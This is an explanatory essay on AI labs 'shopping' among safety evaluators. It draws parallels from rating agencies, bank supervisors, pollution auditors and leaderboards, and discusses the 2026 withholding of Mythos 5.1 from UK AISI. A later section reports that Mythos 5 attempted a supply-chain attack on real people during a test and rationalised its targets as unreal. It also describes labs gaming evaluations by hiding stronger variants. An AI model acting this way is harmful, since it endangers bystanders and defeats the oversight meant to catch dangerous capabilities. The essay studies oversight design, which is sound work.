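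That looks more like sellers playing the agencies against each other. A 2013 US Justice Department lawsuit alleged that an S&P employee arranged a meeting in 2004 about adjusting the criteria for some products because of the "ongoing threat of losing deals". S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle the case and related state claims.

### Banks that change supervisors

The closest parallel to labs shopping among government evaluators is banking, because American banks can change their main supervisor by changing the type of licence they hold. The Washington Post found in *By Switching Their Charters, Banks Skirt Supervision* (2009) that at least 30 banks since 2000 had escaped federal action by moving to state supervision.

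In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (2014), Federal Reserve economist Marcelo Rezende found a wider pattern. Supervisors rated incoming banks more favourably than similar banks they already oversaw, and the banks that had switched failed more often than their ratings suggested. This is fairly good evidence that supervisors compete for banks by being lenient. Richard Rosen's earlier study, *Is Three a Crowd?* (2003), was more favourable to competition. It found signs that supervisors specialise and that banks move to one that suits their business. A lab could likewise prefer UK AISI because its hacking tests are better.

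Supervisors had a financial reason to compete for banks, since many of them depended on fees from the banks they oversaw. In March 2007 Countrywide, a huge mortgage lender, moved to one of these supervisors, the Office of Thrift Supervision. Less than a year later, Countrywide had to sell itself to Bank of America. The new supervisor didn't cause the collapse, because Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before it moved. But the move shows that even a very large and risky company could choose its supervisor.

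In 2010 Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and made it harder for banks under serious enforcement orders to switch regulators. A similar rule for AI would stop a lab from taking a model with an unfixed flaw to a different tester. CAISI and UK AISI don't charge labs fees, which removes one reason bank regulators were lenient, but they do compete for early access, which labs control.

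### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that a government can stop this kind of shopping comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 factories, they randomly selected about half for a new system with four changes:

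- the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random
- auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund
- other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. The factories then polluted less, and the dirtiest ones made the largest cuts.

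Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not from better or more honest auditors. But because the main changes were introduced together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

AI tests are harder to check than pollution audits, where a technician can measure the same chimney again. If two teams get different results from the same model, one may have been dishonest, or may just have written better instructions for the model. Evaluators would have to save full records of their tests so that a second team could repeat them exactly.

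### Choosing the best variant of a model

Some AI labs have already chosen which of their results appear on a public leaderboard. Visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for the better of two anonymous answers to the same question, and the site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Shivalika Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many private variants of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

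The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069. A lab that submits enough variants will get some good scores by chance, even if none of its variants is better. The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness, arguing that any company could test variants and that new votes after a release correct a lucky score. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised, although that doesn't affect the count of variants.

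New votes help only if the lab releases the same model that earned the score. Meta publicised the high ranking of an experimental version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, but the version people could download ranked far lower.

The leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, and a low score on it harms nobody. A lab would want a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, and it could get one by submitting several variants and showing only the weakest variant's results. The danger would be greatest if the lab then released a different variant. No published evidence shows that a lab has done this with a government tester, but outsiders could not easily discover it without a public list of the versions tested.

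### The US-first request of September 2026

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. Like their predecessors, they were one model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI, and said it was available only to a set of American organisations for now.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the same week. OpenAI rates Astra as having "critical" hacking ability and released it on 3 September. OpenAI had shared an extremely capable model with UK AISI and Anthropic had not, and at first it looked as if Anthropic had simply made a different choice.

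A different explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked for American officials to test new models first. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, Stan reported. On 25 September, City AM's *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026) said that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request already. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had acknowledged that the institute did not have the model, but said it still had strong relationships with all the frontier developers.

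The restriction lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed it, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. The reversal covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

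Narayan announced the restored access on 12 October, saying that a country that relies on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", Stan reported.

### Shopping by labs, or rivalry between states?

Anthropic had a possible motive for avoiding UK AISI. In July, during one of the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such attacks reach their victims through software or services they trust. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) reported the exclusion alongside these findings but noted that Anthropic had not linked the two.

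Anthropic did let METR, a private American evaluator, test Mythos 5.1. METR had access for 10 business days, including to the model's reasoning, under an unpaid agreement (METR, 2026). But it examined how well the model could do AI research, not how well it could hack. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and a staff interview. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. Anthropic's system card then cited METR's findings as consistent with Anthropic's own judgement that the risk from automated AI research was low.

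On the available evidence, it would be unfair to say that Anthropic replaced a tester that had embarrassed it with one whose summary it could edit. METR's work addressed a different question from UK AISI's hacking tests, and METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's risk reports.

The case for state control is stronger. The White House made the same request to OpenAI, and access returned after the White House changed its mind. American officials had already signalled in June, after the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that there was "zero chance" of a British exemption (Koopman 2026, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*). From late June, the government also approved which trusted partners received covered models early.

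UK AISI's later conduct also makes retaliation a less likely explanation. On 23 October, less than two weeks after Narayan's announcement, it published a fuller investigation of the July attack, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). In simulated repeats of the test, Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems. If Anthropic had cut off access to punish such findings, this report should have put access at risk again, but there is no public sign that it did.

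UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which doesn't fit a senior American official's explanation that testing in the United States first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". OpenAI may have completed the American tests first, or the White House may have made its request to OpenAI later. Anthropic also had more reason than OpenAI to be cautious, because the Commerce Department could reimpose the export controls it had lifted in June. It isn't clear from the public record which explanation is right.

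The episode therefore looks more like a government deciding who could test American models than a lab looking for an easier test. The motive may have been security more than rivalry, since the official said the aim was to protect American systems first. But the result for the public was similar to shopping, because the model went to American reviewers, whose results the public could not read while CAISI's reports were paused, and not to an evaluator that regularly publishes its results. Kelly reported fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

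UK AISI could still examine Fable 5.1, the public version of the same underlying model, from 1 September. But it would have had to work through stronger safeguards, and its findings would have come too late to influence the launch.

### Private verifiers that labs choose and pay

Labs would have many more chances to shop if private companies did the official testing. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes such a system. A government would decide what results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Recent bills have included similar private verifiers, and California's SB 813 would have tied legal protection to their certificates.

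Like a FINRA for AI, private verifiers could offer higher pay and more distance from the president, and they could also hire foreign experts. Hadfield and Clark want the government to watch the private regulators and withdraw the licences of those that fail. The scheme depends on the government doing this well, because customers may reward the wrong qualities.

American car inspections show how that happens. In New York, drivers could choose which private garage tested their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, by Victor Manuel Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013), examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars more often and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The garages competed by offering the leniency customers wanted, which exposed other people to more pollution.

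A lab's incentives would be similar but the sums much larger. Suppose that a verifier makes a profit of $2 million a year from a lab, and that failing the lab's model brings a 50% chance of losing its business for five years. The expected loss is

> 50% × 5 × $2 million = $5 million

Suppose a verifier gains $5 million by being lenient. If it wrongly passes a model, there is a 2% chance that a disaster reveals the mistake and the verifier loses a licence worth $50 million. Its expected loss is $1 million, so it profits from leniency. Being strict would be more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence were above 10%.

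The July text of the FRONTIER Act relied on a similar threat to verifiers' licences, but disasters are too rare to be much of a threat by themselves. Regular rechecks could raise the chance of detection without waiting for a disaster.

### Would the remedies work for AI?

*Random assignment* prevents a lab from picking its evaluator or threatening to leave for a more lenient one. It needs a pool of evaluators that can all do the work. A government could randomly assign a dozen private verifiers, but only two government institutes test most frontier models, which leaves few options for a draw. Their skills also differ, and a draw could send a model with advanced hacking skills to a team of biologists. A sensible scheme would draw separately for each type of danger and keep the same evaluator long enough for it to learn the lab's systems. The law would also have to require the lab to accept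 the result, since otherwise the lab could refuse testing until it got an evaluator it liked.

Under *pooled funding*, a central fund pays the verifier the same amount whatever it finds, so the verifier doesn't lose a fee when it offends a client. In the worked example, this removes the $5 million loss. The verifier still depends on the lab in other ways, since even an unpaid evaluator like METR needs the lab to provide the model and much of the evidence.

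*Shared results* mainly stop labs from picking the best of several tests. Suppose that half of the models labs submit are dangerous, and that evaluators misjudge 10% of safe models and 10% of dangerous ones. If a lab uses one evaluator and gets a pass, the chance that its model is dangerous is 10%. If it uses three and tells the public only that at least one passed the model, the chance is 21%. If the public also learned that the other two had failed it, the chance would be 90%.

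Rating agencies accepted a rule of this kind in 2008, when they agreed with New York's attorney general to charge for their first look at a mortgage product, even if the seller then hired another agency, and to disclose which products they had looked at. An AI version would require every evaluator to register a test before starting it and to tell the others the result. Evaluators could do this confidentially, so criminals would learn nothing, but more organizations would hold a lab's secrets. They could reduce that risk by sharing the verdict, the version tested and the general type of any flaw, but not how to exploit it.

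Labs would save the most time if governments accepted each other's tests. Under a US-first rule, governments test one after another. If American officials used the full 30 days under the executive order and UK AISI then took 20 business days, or about four weeks, the lab would wait around 58 days. With mutual recognition, the wait could be 30 days or less.

But recognition also makes shopping easier, because the most lenient evaluator's verdict becomes valid everywhere. Medical device makers in Europe could get a certificate from any of dozens of approved private bodies and then sell across the European Union. In 2012 journalists from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant modelled on one that its maker had recalled for safety reasons. Deborah Cohen's *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* (2012) reports that they found a body willing to approve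 it.

Governments could avoid much of this danger by accepting one another's evidence while reaching their own verdicts. CAISI could give UK AISI the records of its tests, for example, and UK AISI could repeat a random sample, add tests of its own and reach a separate conclusion. The lab would have to run most tests only once. The American and British institutes came close to this with their 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this requires each government to let the other see the model, and for a few weeks in September 2026 the White House would not allow that.
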